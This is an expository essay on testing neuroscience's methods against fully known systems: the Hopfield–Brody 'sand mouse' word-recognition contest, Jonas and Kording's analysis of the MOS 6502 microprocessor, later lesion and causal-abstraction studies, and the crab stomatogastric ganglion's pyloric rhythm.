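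On 14 December, Hopfield and Brody named a group led by David MacKay at Cambridge University as the winner and Benjamin Rahn, a graduate student at the California Institute of Technology, as the runner-up. The announcement, Princeton University's *Neuroscience contest prompts "thinking about thinking"*, doesn't give the number of entries, but it reports 17,000 extra visitors to the website in the week after newspapers covered the contest, and 4,000 downloads of the paper. According to Times Higher Education's *UK physicists crack mouse brain puzzle* (2000), the Cambridge group needed only an hour.

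### How the mouse recognises a word

Hopfield and Brody published the answer in a second paper with the same main title, *What is a moment?* (2001). Sebastian Wills, a member of the Cambridge group, wrote a fuller account in his doctoral thesis, *Computation with Spiking Neurons* (2004).

Area A first divides the sound into 20 frequency bands and detects when the sound in each band starts, peaks and stops. That gives 60 types of event, of which the mouse uses 40. Each event starts 20 currents at the same level, and each current then falls to zero at its own constant rate. The level of a current therefore shows how long ago its event happened.

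To train the mouse on a word, Hopfield and Brody chose one current from each of the 40 groups so that all 40 would fall to the same level at the same moment. Their illustration uses three events, at 0.075, 0.150 and 0.300 seconds. Suppose the three currents should all reach half their starting level at 0.6 seconds, which is 0.525, 0.450 and 0.300 seconds after the events. A current reaches half its starting level halfway through its decay time, so the decay times must be 1.05, 0.90 and 0.60 seconds, all within the mouse's range.

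The table shows the levels of these three currents for the original word, the same word spoken 20% more slowly, and the same three events in reverse.

| Decay time of current | Original: event at, level at 0.60 s | Slower: event at, level at 0.72 s | Reversed: event at, level at 0.60 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 s | 0.075 s, 0.50 | 0.09 s, 0.40 | 0.300 s, 0.71 |
| 0.90 s | 0.150 s, 0.50 | 0.18 s, 0.40 | 0.225 s, 0.58 |
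| 0.60 s | 0.300 s, 0.50 | 0.36 s, 0.40 | 0.075 s, 0.13 |

In the slower version the currents still meet, only later and at a lower level. In the reversed version they never do.

The slower version works because of a general property of these currents. Write tᵢ for the time of event i, and τᵢ for the decay time of the current chosen for it. The level at time t depends only on (t − tᵢ)/τᵢ, the fraction of the decay that is over. The currents meet at time T if

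(T − tᵢ)/τᵢ is the same for every i.

If the speaker stretches the word by a factor s, event i happens at s·tᵢ. At time s·T the fraction is then

(sT − stᵢ)/τᵢ = s(T − tᵢ)/τᵢ,

which is s times its old value for every event. The fractions were equal before, so they are still equal. This doesn't require the currents to fall in a straight line. Any shape will do, as long as all the currents share it and differ only in how fast they go through it.

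The tolerance has limits. Wills explains that a cell in area W fires only if its current is above about a third of the maximum. In the three-event example, stretching the word by more than a third makes the currents meet below that level, after the cells have stopped firing. The argument also assumes that the speaker stretches every part of the word equally, which real speakers do only roughly.

Each of the 40 chosen currents drives one α cell and one β cell. Cells with equal currents fire at equal rates, about 30 spikes per second at half the maximum current, but not necessarily at the same moments. To synchronize them, Hopfield and Brody weakly connected all the chosen cells to one another. When one α cell fires, it gives the others a small push. This makes little difference to most of them, but a cell that was about to fire does so immediately, and the two then fire together as long as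 their rates remain similar. As more cells synchronize, their combined push on the rest grows stronger.

The β cells prevent this excitation from adding up. If the α cells acted alone, their constant input would make the others fire faster, and the firing rates would no longer track the falling currents. The inhibition from a β cell carries the same total charge as the excitation from its partner but arrives more slowly. A cell close to its threshold fires before the inhibition arrives, and in any other cell the two cancel out.

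The γ cell for "one" receives input from all the cells chosen for that word. It leaks current quickly, with a time constant of 6 milliseconds compared with 20 for the α and β cells, so the effects of spikes that arrive at scattered times fade before they can add up. When the chosen cells fire together, their combined input pushes the γ cell over its threshold, and it fires on nearly every cycle until their firing rates drift apart again.

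Hopfield and Brody call this operation "many are now equal" and suggest it may be as basic to networks of spiking neurons as the firing threshold is to a single neuron. It is barely detectable in any one α cell. Most spoken words trigger all 40 types of event, so the cells chosen for "one" also fire during "three", at much the same rates. A tuning curve would show that an α cell prefers the start of a sound at a certain frequency, but it would show nothing about words. The computation depends on a relation between signals, as it did in the adder, where unit S had flat curves for x and y.

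### Deducing the mechanism from missing spikes

Wills describes the finished mechanism but not the order in which the Cambridge group worked it out. Hopfield and Brody did publish a chain of reasoning in an appendix to their second paper, to support their claim that the data in the first were sufficient.

It begins with the γ cell's burst of evenly spaced spikes. The γ cell could generate this rhythm itself, as some neurons do, or the rhythm could come from an input that pulses or one that rises to a steady level and stays there for a while. The slice experiments rule out the cell itself, because they show that it is an integrate-and-fire neuron, which can't generate bursts on its own.

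To determine whether the γ cell's input was steady or pulsing, Hopfield and Brody compared the cell's spikes across repeated trials. When they shifted the trials slightly in time, the spikes lined up almost perfectly, except that a few were missing. This left gaps two or even four times as long as usual, after which the cell resumed firing in its original rhythm. A noisy but steady input would have lengthened some intervals and shortened others, and the trials would soon have drifted out of alignment. The rhythm must therefore have come from the input, which kept pulsing even when the γ cell didn't fire.

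The α and β cells supply the γ cell's input, and their synapses are so weak that many of these cells must fire together to drive it. Cells that fire together several times in a row must have similar intervals between their spikes, and so must receive similar currents. Those currents come mostly from area A, where they decay at many different rates. The obvious next step is to look for a moment when the decaying currents cross. Once the crossing lines are drawn, the tolerance for slow and fast speech is easy to find.

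Physiologists usually summarise such recordings by pooling the spikes from many trials into a histogram and smoothing it, which would have hidden the decisive clue. In their first paper, Hopfield and Brody smoothed the histograms with a Gaussian curve that had a standard deviation of 12 milliseconds. This shrinks a rhythm of 45 beats per second to about 0.3% of its original amplitude, even if the trials line up perfectly. But they also printed the individual spikes above each histogram, where the gaps were visible.

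The histograms for the α cells also showed a difference that was probably a side effect of the connections among the α and β cells. About 400 milliseconds after a sound began, the α cells fired slightly more if it was speech than if it was a pure tone. This was the earliest response specific to speech anywhere in the circuit, so a physiologist might well have spent a long time investigating it. The first paper, which adopts the viewpoint of a puzzled experimenter, describes its role as unknown. The second paper's explanation does not use it.

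Brody said that both winners had shown how deduction could lead to the answer "and only to this answer". That seems right about the principle but not about the circuit, because the second paper describes other circuits with the same properties, including one in which area A drives only the α cells, which then drive the β cells.

In the mouse, one cell can belong to the sets for several patterns. This saves cells, but if there are too many patterns, nearly all the cells end up connected and synchronise for every sound, a state that Hopfield and Brody call "epileptic". The Cambridge group's own network, which won the building part of the contest, instead had ten separate groups of 40 pairs of cells. The groups could not interfere with one another, but they used all 800 cells that the rules allowed, so an eleventh word would have needed more.

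Wills tested that network on 500 recordings, with five speakers saying each digit ten times. If two or more spikes count as recognition, the network recognised 49 of the 50 recordings of "one", but it also responded to 29 of the 50 recordings of "seven", so it was far from a good speech recogniser. Still, building it was a stricter test of understanding than writing an essay, because a vague explanation doesn't determine which cells to connect. The group had recovered the principle but not the mouse's actual wiring. The principle alone is enough to predict the results of some lesions. For example, cutting the connections among the cells chosen for "one" should stop the mouse recognising the word while hardly changing how fast any α cell fires.

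### Deduction or more data

"Data gathering is getting out of hand," Hopfield told Blakeslee. He thought that neuroscientists who couldn't explain a system tended to collect more data, or to suppose that its cells had some undiscovered property, when the facts they already had might be enough. He and Brody wrote in the first paper that if the mouse had been a real animal, they too would have been inclined to credit its abilities to unknown cell types or complicated cell biology, and would have missed the principle.

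The contest supports part of this complaint. The missing spikes were in the first figure of the first paper, so finding them took no new experiment. But the deduction also required a lot of data: repeated trials with the same sound, slice recordings from every type of cell in area W, and a survey of decay rates across area A. Without the slice recordings, nobody could have ruled out that the γ cell produced the bursts itself. The contest is better evidence that averaging can discard important information than that neuroscientists collect too much data.

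Some colleagues were sceptical at the time. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute told Blakeslee the prize was an "advertising gimmick", though he also called the contest a good lesson for experimentalists, who he said should look for the theory beneath their data. Zachary Mainen of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory said whether the contest was a stunt or a lesson would depend on how the answer turned out.

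A more serious objection is that a puzzle designed around one principle is easier than a brain. Hopfield and Brody guaranteed that their organism had no hidden components, and the reasoning depends heavily on that guarantee because elimination works only if the list of alternatives is complete. In a real animal, the slice might have lost a chemical signal that makes the γ cell burst in the intact brain, or the cell might receive input from an area that nobody had recorded. Each step would then be only probable, and five independent steps that are each 80% likely to be right have only about a 33% chance of all being right. Often it would make more sense to run another experiment to test the weakest step.

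The guarantee also gave the entrants a reason to keep thinking when they were stuck, because they knew that an answer existed and that the data were sufficient to find it. A neuroscientist who is stuck can't tell whether the data are insufficient or nobody has thought about them hard enough. Hopfield and Brody also gave a substantial hint in the first paper by saying that the network uses its neurons collectively and not as logic elements. MacKay had co-written a 1996 paper on storing memories in the timing of spikes, so his group knew this kind of idea well. If they did need only an hour, that background was part of the reason.

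Hopfield and Brody wrote that they didn't know whether long chains of deduction would be useful in neurobiology, but that the question was worth raising. Hopfield was more confident about the mechanism and expected many real brains to turn out to compute this way, although Princeton University acknowledged there was no direct evidence for it. The second paper proposes looking for a brief burst of rhythmic electrical activity, at roughly 30 to 60 cycles per second, where and when a brain recognises something. But researchers had already observed such bursts often, and other mechanisms can produce synchrony, so finding one would be weak support. A better test would be to record many cells at once and check whether they synchronise when their firing rates cross.

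It may also matter that the entrants had only one principle to find. Once they understood how the mouse recognised "one", they understood how it recognised the other nine patterns, because Hopfield and Brody had built all ten detectors by the same method. An animal's circuit may not be so uniform. A microprocessor, which other researchers later used as an artificial test animal, is less uniform than the mouse, although it too has no hidden parts.

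## A microprocessor studied with the methods of neuroscience

The sand mouse contest tested whether people could infer a mechanism from laboratory data, whereas Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the laboratory methods. They recorded from a chip that engineers understand completely, as if it were an animal, and analysed the recordings with standard tools of neuroscience. In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas explains that they wanted to avoid a circular problem: researchers need the right data to tell whether an analysis method works, but they need a working method to tell whether the data are worth collecting.

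The chip was the MOS 6502, which ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and, in a virtually identical version, Atari's video game console. A group called Visual6502 had already reconstructed its wiring by dissolving the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographing the silicon through a microscope, and tracing the layers in the images partly by software and partly by hand. Jonas and Kording treated the 3,510 switching transistors in the resulting netlist as the units. Another 1,018 transistors only hold a wire at high voltage until something pulls it low. A simulator built from the netlist calculates the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor, and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. As "behaviours", Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

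They therefore had a complete wiring diagram, the rule each transistor follows and a record without noise, and they could force any transistor into any state. They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor is a finite-state machine that reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then either changes its own stored state or acts on the world outside. It stores its state in registers that each hold one byte, or eight binary digits. The arithmetic logic unit, which does the sums, contains an adder for whole bytes. This adder is made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. The 3,510 transistors therefore include several circuits similar to von Neumann's four-element circuit. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the methods would lead an investigator toward this hierarchy.

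### Sorting transistors by their connections

They first analyzed the chip's wiring, using an algorithm they had developed in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014) to sort cells into types by how they connect. The algorithm assumes that every cell belongs to an unknown group, and that the chance of a connection between two cells depends only on their groups and the distance between them. It then searches for the grouping that makes the actual wiring most probable. A transistor has a gate that turns it on and off and two other terminals that it joins when it is on, so for the chip the algorithm handled the connections between each kind of terminal separately.

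Jonas and Kording applied a grouping algorithm to the transistors in the region of the microprocessor that holds three registers, called X, Y and S. One of the groups it found contained the "clocked" transistors, which store digits from one step to the next. The transistors in two groups had a terminal wired to ground and mostly worked as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Another group controlled when the three registers took data from, or put data onto, a shared set of wires.

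The earlier paper presents this as a success, because computer architects would recognise the groups. The 2017 paper calls the same result "superficially impressive" and says it leaves us nowhere near understanding the processor. Both judgements seem fair. The chip has only one physical type of switching transistor, so the algorithm had distinguished the transistors' roles from their connections alone, which is more informative than a list of wires. But the names of those roles came from the original schematics. Without them, an investigator would have a map of a few coloured groups and would still have to work out that one of them stores digits.

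### The *Donkey Kong* transistor

Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether the console could still start each game.

| Effect of the lesion | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.)

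Some of the 186 transistors are needed to start *Donkey Kong* but not the other two games, so by the usual logic of lesion studies they are *Donkey Kong* transistors. *Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017) compares the procedure to the work of the nineteenth-century neurologist Paul Broca, who inferred the functions of brain regions from his patients' injuries. Jonas and Kording call the finding about the chip "grossly misleading".

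The transistors carry out simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that any program can use. *Donkey Kong* and *Pitfall* differ because of the programs in their cartridges, which are outside the processor. Suppose *Donkey Kong* subtracts during startup and the other two games subtract only later. A lesion to a transistor that the chip needs for subtraction would then stop only *Donkey Kong*. Adding a fourth game that also subtracts during startup would move the transistor to another row of the table, even though the chip had not changed.

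The scoring rule for the games makes such accidents more likely. A game counted as working if the console drew its first frame, so a lesion that ruined every later frame was scored as having "no effect". The choice of score mattered in the same way for unit C of the four-unit adder.

The results also depend on the kind of lesion. Jonas and Kording forced transistors to stay on rather than removing them. In a chip of this type, the output wire of a gate stays high unless transistors connect it to ground. A NAND gate has two transistors one after the other on the path to ground, so its output goes low only when both are on. If one of them is always on, the gate still responds to its other input. In a NOR gate, the two transistors are side by side, so the same lesion keeps the output low whatever the inputs are. A transistor that is normally on throughout the start-up will seem unnecessary even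 if the chip depends on it, because the lesion doesn't change its state. Forcing transistors off might have produced quite a different table.

Jonas and Kording thought lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip do only one thing, such as repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. A lesion that disrupted addition but not copying would then be good evidence about the adder. They pointed out that this problem is worse in neuroscience because it is extremely hard, and may be impossible, to find a behaviour that uses only one function of the brain.

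Lesion studies are somewhat more informative when the damaged parts are larger. Brown had imagined a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and finds that the ones with a faulty display all have damage to the video card. That finding is true and would help someone repair the display. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling the console's whole graphics chip might separate functions in the same way, but they don't count knowing where a function is as understanding it.

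### Recordings that look like a brain's

Jonas and Kording treated transistors like neurons by counting each switch from off to on as a spike. They then plotted tuning curves, with the number of spikes in the preceding 100 time steps against the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned. Some had a single preferred brightness and others had more complicated curves, much like neurons in the visual system.

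Jonas and Kording show five of these transistors, none of which is directly involved in the brightness of pixels. They suspect that the tuning comes from differences between stages of the game. If the program does one kind of work while it draws a dark area and another while it draws a bright one, any transistor that is busier during one of them will have a preferred brightness. So a tuning curve can pick out a unit that has nothing to do with the computation, and it can also miss a unit that performs it, like unit S in the adder. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a paper that draws on the study, overstates the result when it describes the transistors' selectivity as indistinguishable from that recorded in sensory cortex, because only a few transistors were strongly tuned.

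The correlations between transistors also resembled those between neurons. Jonas and Kording recorded which of 64 transistors spiked together during the first 100 milliseconds of *Space Invaders*, patterns that physiologists call spike words. Although most pairs of transistors had little or no correlation, shuffling the data greatly changed the distribution of the number of spikes per word, which would not have happened if the transistors had been independent.

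These two results are compatible because weak correlations add up. If N units are each active with probability p, and the average correlation between pairs is ρ, the number of active units has the variance

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

For 64 units and a correlation of only 0.02, the expression in square brackets is 2.26, so the variance is more than twice what it would be for independent units. Physiologists have found the same combination of weak pairwise and strong overall correlation in nervous systems, and often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. But the chip also shows this combination, and it contains only simple switches, so the pattern seems to be weak evidence of what a circuit computes.

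Jonas and Kording also imitated recordings of whole regions. An electrode between neurons picks up a slow signal, the local field potential, which is roughly the summed activity of the cells nearby. They calculated an equivalent for several regions of the chip by adding up the switching around a point and smoothing the total over time. The signals contained rhythms that differed between regions, and their power fell with frequency roughly as a power law, much as it does in brain recordings. This resemblance surprised Jonas and Kording, who had expected much sharper peaks in the chip's frequencies. Some neuroscientists regard such a power law as a strong sign of self-organised criticality, a condition in which a system keeps itself at the boundary between activity that dies out and activity that spreads, but this is very hard to believe of a processor. The rhythms came from repetition in the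 program and revealed little about the flow of information.

### Which region drives which

The method that came closest to the hierarchy was Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to infer which brain regions influence one another. A signal X "Granger-causes" a signal Y if the past of X helps to predict Y better than the past of Y alone. The test compares two equations:

Y(t) = Σ aₖ·Y(t − k) + e(t)

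Y(t) = Σ cₖ·Y(t − k) + Σ bₖ·X(t − k) + u(t)

Here e and u are the errors that remain after fitting the coefficients a, b and c, and k runs over the past 20 steps in this study. The usual measure of strength is ln(var e / var u), which is zero if X doesn't improve the prediction. Jonas and Kording used a conditional version, which also includes the past of the other recorded regions in both equations. Otherwise, a region that acts on another only through a third would seem to act on it directly.

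They applied the test to their five regional signals. Two came from parts of the decoder, which translates each instruction into control signals. The others came from the registers, the accumulator (the register that receives the results of sums) and the status bits, which record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero.

| Result of the test | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|
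| The decoder influences the status bits | It does |
| The decoder influences the registers | It does |
| The registers influence the accumulator | They do |
| In *Donkey Kong*, the two parts of the decoder communicate | They work independently |
| In *Pitfall*, the accumulator does not influence the registers | It does |

This is a better record than the study's reputation suggests, and an investigator who knew nothing about processors could have made some use of the three correct results. But nothing in the output distinguishes them from the two errors. The connection found between the parts of the decoder probably reflects a common cause. Both parts respond to the same instruction, and if one responds slightly earlier, its past will help to predict the other. The conditional test can't correct for a common cause that wasn't recorded. In *Pitfall*, the analysis missed the accumulator's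 influence on the registers. The accumulator affects them only when the program moves data that way, which may have happened rarely in the short stretch analysed.

Granger causality fails in a more basic way on the adder. With random inputs, changing a digit on x always changes the output of S two steps later, but the digit and the output are uncorrelated, so the standard test, which fits linear equations, detects no influence. Granger causality measures whether one signal improves a particular kind of prediction of another, so inferring causes from it requires further assumptions.

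### Six signals in place of 3,510

The last method, dimensionality reduction, used every transistor at once. It replaces the record of many units with a few signals whose mixtures approximately reproduce it. Jonas and Kording used a form called non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a table X of all units' activity over time by the product of two smaller tables, W and H. These tables contain no negative numbers and are chosen to make the squared difference between X and WH as small as possible. One contains the time courses of the new signals, called components, and the other contains each component's weight in each unit.

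For example, three components exactly reproduce the aligned record of the four-unit adder. The first drives A and S when a column totals 1, the second drives A and B when it totals 2, and the third drives all four units when it totals 3. Other solutions may also fit, and the algorithm isn't guaranteed to find this one. An analyst who found these components would be close to the idea of a column total, but not yet to the idea of adding numbers.

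For the chip, they analysed 100,000 time steps of *Space Invaders* and kept six components, which reduced 351 million numbers to about 621,000. They compared the components with 25 signals of known purpose. One component closely followed the chip's clock, the regular pulse that synchronises the transistors, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third followed the read-write signal, which shows whether the processor is reading from memory or writing to it.

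These matches reflect real features of the 6502, which uses a two-phase clock and switches between reading and writing. A physiologist who found a component like this in a brain would often conclude that the matching variable matters to the brain, but here the match reveals very little about how the chip processes information. The comparison also favored the method. Jonas and Kording chose six components because that number gave the most interpretable result, and they displayed the clearest matches out of 150 possible pairs of component and signal. They could do this only because they had a list of 25 meaningful signals, which a physiologist wouldn't have.

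"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests several reasons for the poor result. The recordings covered only a few games and few of the chip's internal states. The method adds components together, whereas transistors, like neurons, combine their inputs in ways that addition doesn't capture. It also puts all the components on one level, so it can't represent an adder that is part of a larger unit.

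### Is the chip a fair test?

Michael Lewicki, who studies neural processing at Case Western Reserve University, told Communications of the ACM that brains and chips are "not really comparable". He argued that one group's failure to understand a microprocessor doesn't mean that a whole field, with decades to develop specialised tools and theories, will fail with the brain. Jonas and Kording agree that a brain is not a processor and that people should be careful about generalising from one to the other, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is deterministic, it is tiny, and it has one type of switching transistor, whereas the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron. They see little reason to expect the same methods to give more meaningful results on brains.

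That answer is good but incomplete, because the chip differs from a brain in a way that puts the methods at a disadvantage. A general-purpose processor uses the same adder for every sum in every program, so hardly any of its parts are specific to one behaviour. Lesions and tuning curves work best on circuits whose parts have particular jobs, and some animals have such parts. Jonas and Kording mention H1, a single neuron in the fly whose loss can markedly affect behaviour. A chip designed for one task might have been a fairer substitute for a small nervous system than a general-purpose one.

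Jonas and Kording largely concede the objection that they recorded only the start of each game. Their simulator ran about 1,000 clock cycles per second, whereas the real chip runs about a million, so ten seconds of a game took roughly three hours to simulate. Nobody had reconstructed the joystick hardware either, so the simulated chip had no player input to respond to. These limits weaken the results that depend on a varied recording, especially the tuning curves and the six components, but they do not affect the analysis of the wiring.

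Another complaint is that Jonas and Kording applied the methods naively. They acknowledge this and describe the study as a check on naive use. They used methods that graduate students learn, and expected newer ones to do somewhat better. They don't discuss a related weakness, which is that everyone who took part already knew about processors. The entrants in the sand mouse contest had to combine clues from different experiments, but Jonas and Kording ran each analysis separately, compared the result with what they already knew, and judged that it fell well short. They showed that the output of these methods is not an explanation, but left open whether a clever person could have built one from it. Their conclusion allows for this, since they say only that neuroscientists would fail with their current approaches.

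A good experimenter would also have chosen better interventions. Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, contrasts the study with work by Vladimirov and colleagues on larval zebrafish. Vladimirov's team recorded nearly all the neurons in the fish's brain while it swam against an illusory current, and identified small groups with similar tuning. Destroying these groups had variable and sometimes surprising effects. In one case the fish swam more often after losing an area that researchers had thought important for swimming. But the team also stimulated small groups directly and observed which other neurons responded, which Jonas and Kording did not try on the chip.

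Benster describes how this could work. You would control the voltages on a single transistor until you knew how it behaved, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then move up to circuits such as the adder. This seems right for the chip. An adder for two bytes and a carry has 17 input bits, and a simulator could go through all 131,072 combinations. But the procedure requires knowing the adder's boundary, because stimulating half of it together with half of a register would produce a confusing table of inputs and outputs. Benster recognises that finding such boundaries is the hard part in a brain, where nobody knows what the modules are or whether there are any.

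### Knowing what to look for

Jonas and Kording name three things that would have helped. One is control over the code running on the chip, which would have let them separate one computation from the rest. Another is better analysis, especially methods that search for hierarchical structure or compare several processors. The third is theory. For example, if they had known that microprocessors contain adders, they could have searched for one.

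Theory probably matters most, because it gives researchers something specific to look for. Someone who knows the eight-row table for binary addition can search the netlist for small groups of transistors that match it. To someone who doesn't know the table, the same transistors are just another group with a complicated response. *The Giant Hippocampus* likewise argues that the study had enough data but lacked a prior theory about which structures do which jobs. Lewicki made the point with an example from astronomy. Astronomers had catalogued the motions of the planets and Kepler had found three laws that described them, but explaining why the planets moved that way required Newton's concepts of force and mass.

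The difficulty is coming up with the theory. People know about adders because they invented them. Jonas and Kording think that if the brain is simple, researchers may eventually guess the right model and confirm it by experiment, but that otherwise they may never converge on it because the number of possible models is enormous. They also think a hypothesis about structure would be reasonably easy to test once someone had the right one.

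### Later tests on games and chips

Other researchers have taken up the suggestion to test methods on systems whose workings are already known. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends such tests for tinnitus research, even on trivial systems. Jonas hoped to move on to much larger processors.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, asked whether Jonas and Kording's lesions had given misleading results because they were made one at a time. They studied a small artificial network that played *Space Invaders*. An evolutionary algorithm had produced both its connections and their weights. The network received 12 numbers that summarised two successive frames and chose one of six actions. It played poorly, averaging 337 points compared with 1,652 for people, but it had clearly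 learned something, since random actions averaged 148.

Removing single neurons suggested that two input neurons were crucial and that a neuron labelled 0 hardly mattered. Among single connections, however, the most damaging one to remove was the connection from neuron 0 to itself, even though removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did no harm. Neuron 0 probably used this connection to inhibit itself. Without it, the neuron would be too active and disturb the others, and removing the neuron would end the disturbance. A similar phenomenon in neurology is the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely restores a behaviour that the first one disrupted.

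Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore lesioned elements in combination and summarised the results with the Shapley value, a concept from game theory for dividing a joint payoff fairly. If units are added one at a time to an empty network, a unit's Shapley value is the change in score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. This matters when either of two units can do a job alone, because removing one at a time makes both look useless. The score rises when the first of the two is added, and each is first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of half the gain. Using 1,000 random orders, they found that neuron 0 was the most important in the network, and traced its importance largely to its connection with itself.

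This corrects a real error in the single lesions, but it would not have fixed the study of the chip. Suppose that no second lesion can undo the damage from lesioning any of the 1,560 transistors needed for all three games. When transistors are added in random order, one from this set then makes a difference only if it is the last of the 1,560 to be added, and each is equally likely to be last. All 1,560 would therefore get the same Shapley value, whether they belonged to the clock, the decoder or the adder. Shapley values also measure how much a unit contributes, not what it does, so even exact values would leave the operation unknown.

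Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) returned to the 6502 in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They studied how to tell whether a finished explanation is right. Their benchmark has ten simulated systems, each with a correct high-level explanation and some deliberately wrong ones. They used it to compare more than thirty ways of scoring explanations.

The score that worked best is a new one, the causal abstraction error. It requires a mapping between the states of the system and the terms of the explanation. You set some of the explanation's variables to chosen values, put the system into a matching state, run both, and measure how much the results differ. You average this over many random choices. You also disturb the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out, to check that they make no difference.

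A two-bit adder in the benchmark shows why intervening matters. One of the wrong explanations reverses the carry, so that 1 means "nothing to carry", and then reverses it back at the next stage. It predicts every sum correctly, so comparing only inputs and outputs can't reveal the mistake. Setting the carry directly does, because the circuit and the explanation then give different sums. In six further experiments with wrong explanations of this sort, the causal abstraction error detected all six errors, while none of the scores based on observation alone detected them consistently. About 30 interventions were enough for most systems. Rarer errors require more interventions, in proportion to 1/p, where p is the fraction of cases in which the explanation is wrong.

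Méloux and colleagues compared three simulators of the 6502, which modeled its transistors, its logic gates and the definitions of its instructions. They created a wrong explanation by damaging the chip so that the highest bit of the accumulator was always 0. An instruction to load 200 then leaves 72 in the accumulator, while an instruction to load 100 works normally. Only values of 128 or more use the highest bit, so about half of all random values reveal the fault.

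People with a knowledge of digital electronics had extracted the gate-level simulator from the chip by hand, so they had completed the step from transistors to gates at which the methods of neuroscience failed. The benchmark doesn't test that step in detail. It compares the simulators only by the contents of their registers and status bits after single instructions, so it can confirm that the instruction definitions correctly describe the chip without identifying a single transistor of the adder. The score doesn't produce explanations either. Méloux and colleagues propose using it to guide an automatic search for them, but they warn that a sufficiently contrived mapping might let a bad explanation pass.

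## The crab's stomach ganglion: thirty neurons with known wiring

The biologist Allen Selverston asked a similar question about real circuits 37 years before Jonas and Kording published their study of the chip. *Are central pattern generators understandable?* (Selverston, 1980) discussed the groups of neurons that produce most rhythmic behaviour. He thought existing techniques were unlikely ever to give a complete understanding of any but the simplest of these, mainly because nobody could identify and characterise all the neurons in one. He also thought the data were usually too thin to test a specific model. Researchers instead made up an explanation for each case, and it usually turned out to be wrong.

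Selverston's remedy had three steps: identify every neuron in the circuit, map their connections, and then study the synapses, whose effects don't simply add together. The journal published the article for other researchers to answer. One reply, *Central pattern generators and neuroethology* (Reingold and Gelperin, 1980), related the question to the study of how nervous systems produce natural behaviour. Selverston was more hopeful thirty years later, writing in *Invertebrate central pattern generator circuits* (2010) that biologists had described a reasonable number of these circuits in enough detail to make a mechanistic explanation possible.

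The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters comes closer than most circuits to meeting his conditions. It is a cluster of 25 to 30 neurons, depending on the species, that controls the movements of the stomach. *Cancer Borealis Stomatogastric Nervous System Dissection* (Gutierrez and Grashow, 2009) explains that in the Jonah crab, three teeth inside the stomach, which form the gastric mill, break up the food, and a filter called the pylorus strains it before it reaches the midgut. The ganglion produces a separate rhythm for each part. According to *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated*, the pyloric rhythm runs all the time with a period of about one second, while the gastric mill rhythm has a period of 6 to 10 seconds and starts only when neurons outside the ganglion trigger it.

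Experimenters can find the same neuron in one animal after another because each neuron reaches particular stomach muscles through a particular nerve. They can also remove the stomach's nervous system and keep it in salt water. *General Principles of Neuronal Co-transmission* notes that the isolated system still produces rhythms much like those in the living crab. The output goes to muscles, so nobody has to guess what it represents, and a decoder only has to find the process that produces it.

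### A pacemaker, inhibition and rebound

In each cycle of the pyloric rhythm, three types of neuron take turns firing a burst of spikes: the pyloric dilator (PD), lateral pyloric (LP) and pyloric (PY) neurons. Prinz, Bucher and Marder measured the rhythm in recordings from 99 lobsters in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004). Their averages give the following timetable, in seconds from the start of the PD burst.

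| Neuron | Burst starts | Burst ends |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.58 |
| LP | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| PY | 1.14 | 1.67 |

The next PD burst starts at 1.51 seconds, so the PY burst overlaps slightly with the new cycle.

The rhythm begins with a pacemaker of three neurons, two PD neurons and one called the anterior burster (AB). The three are kept in step by electrical connections and go on bursting without any rhythmic input. Each burst silences LP and PY by inhibiting them. When it ends, LP and PY fire bursts of their own, an effect called postinhibitory rebound. The H current can contribute to this rebound because it switches on when a neuron's voltage is unusually low and pushes the voltage back up.

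LP rebounds before PY partly because the pacemaker's inhibition of LP is mostly fast, while its inhibition of PY is mostly slow. The fast inhibition comes from AB, whose synapses release glutamate, and the slow inhibition comes from PD, whose synapses release acetylcholine. In the model that Prinz and colleagues used, the fast inhibition decays with a time constant of 40 milliseconds and the slow with one of 100 milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds after the pacemaker stops firing, about 8% of the fast inhibition remains, compared with 37% of the slow. When PY starts firing, it inhibits LP, which helps to end LP's burst, and the next pacemaker burst silences them both. LP also inhibits PY and the PD neurons.

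All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, but someone who had only the recordings might well conclude that PD excites LP, because LP fires soon after PD in every cycle. The wiring diagram rules this out and, together with rebound, explains the order of the bursts. It is much less useful for explaining why a given animal has its particular rhythm.

### What the wiring leaves open

A wiring diagram doesn't include the currents that flow through each neuron's membrane, which vary widely between animals. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements in which the same identified neuron had several times as much of a given current in one animal as in another. So an experimenter who measures every current in one crab can't simply apply the results to the next.

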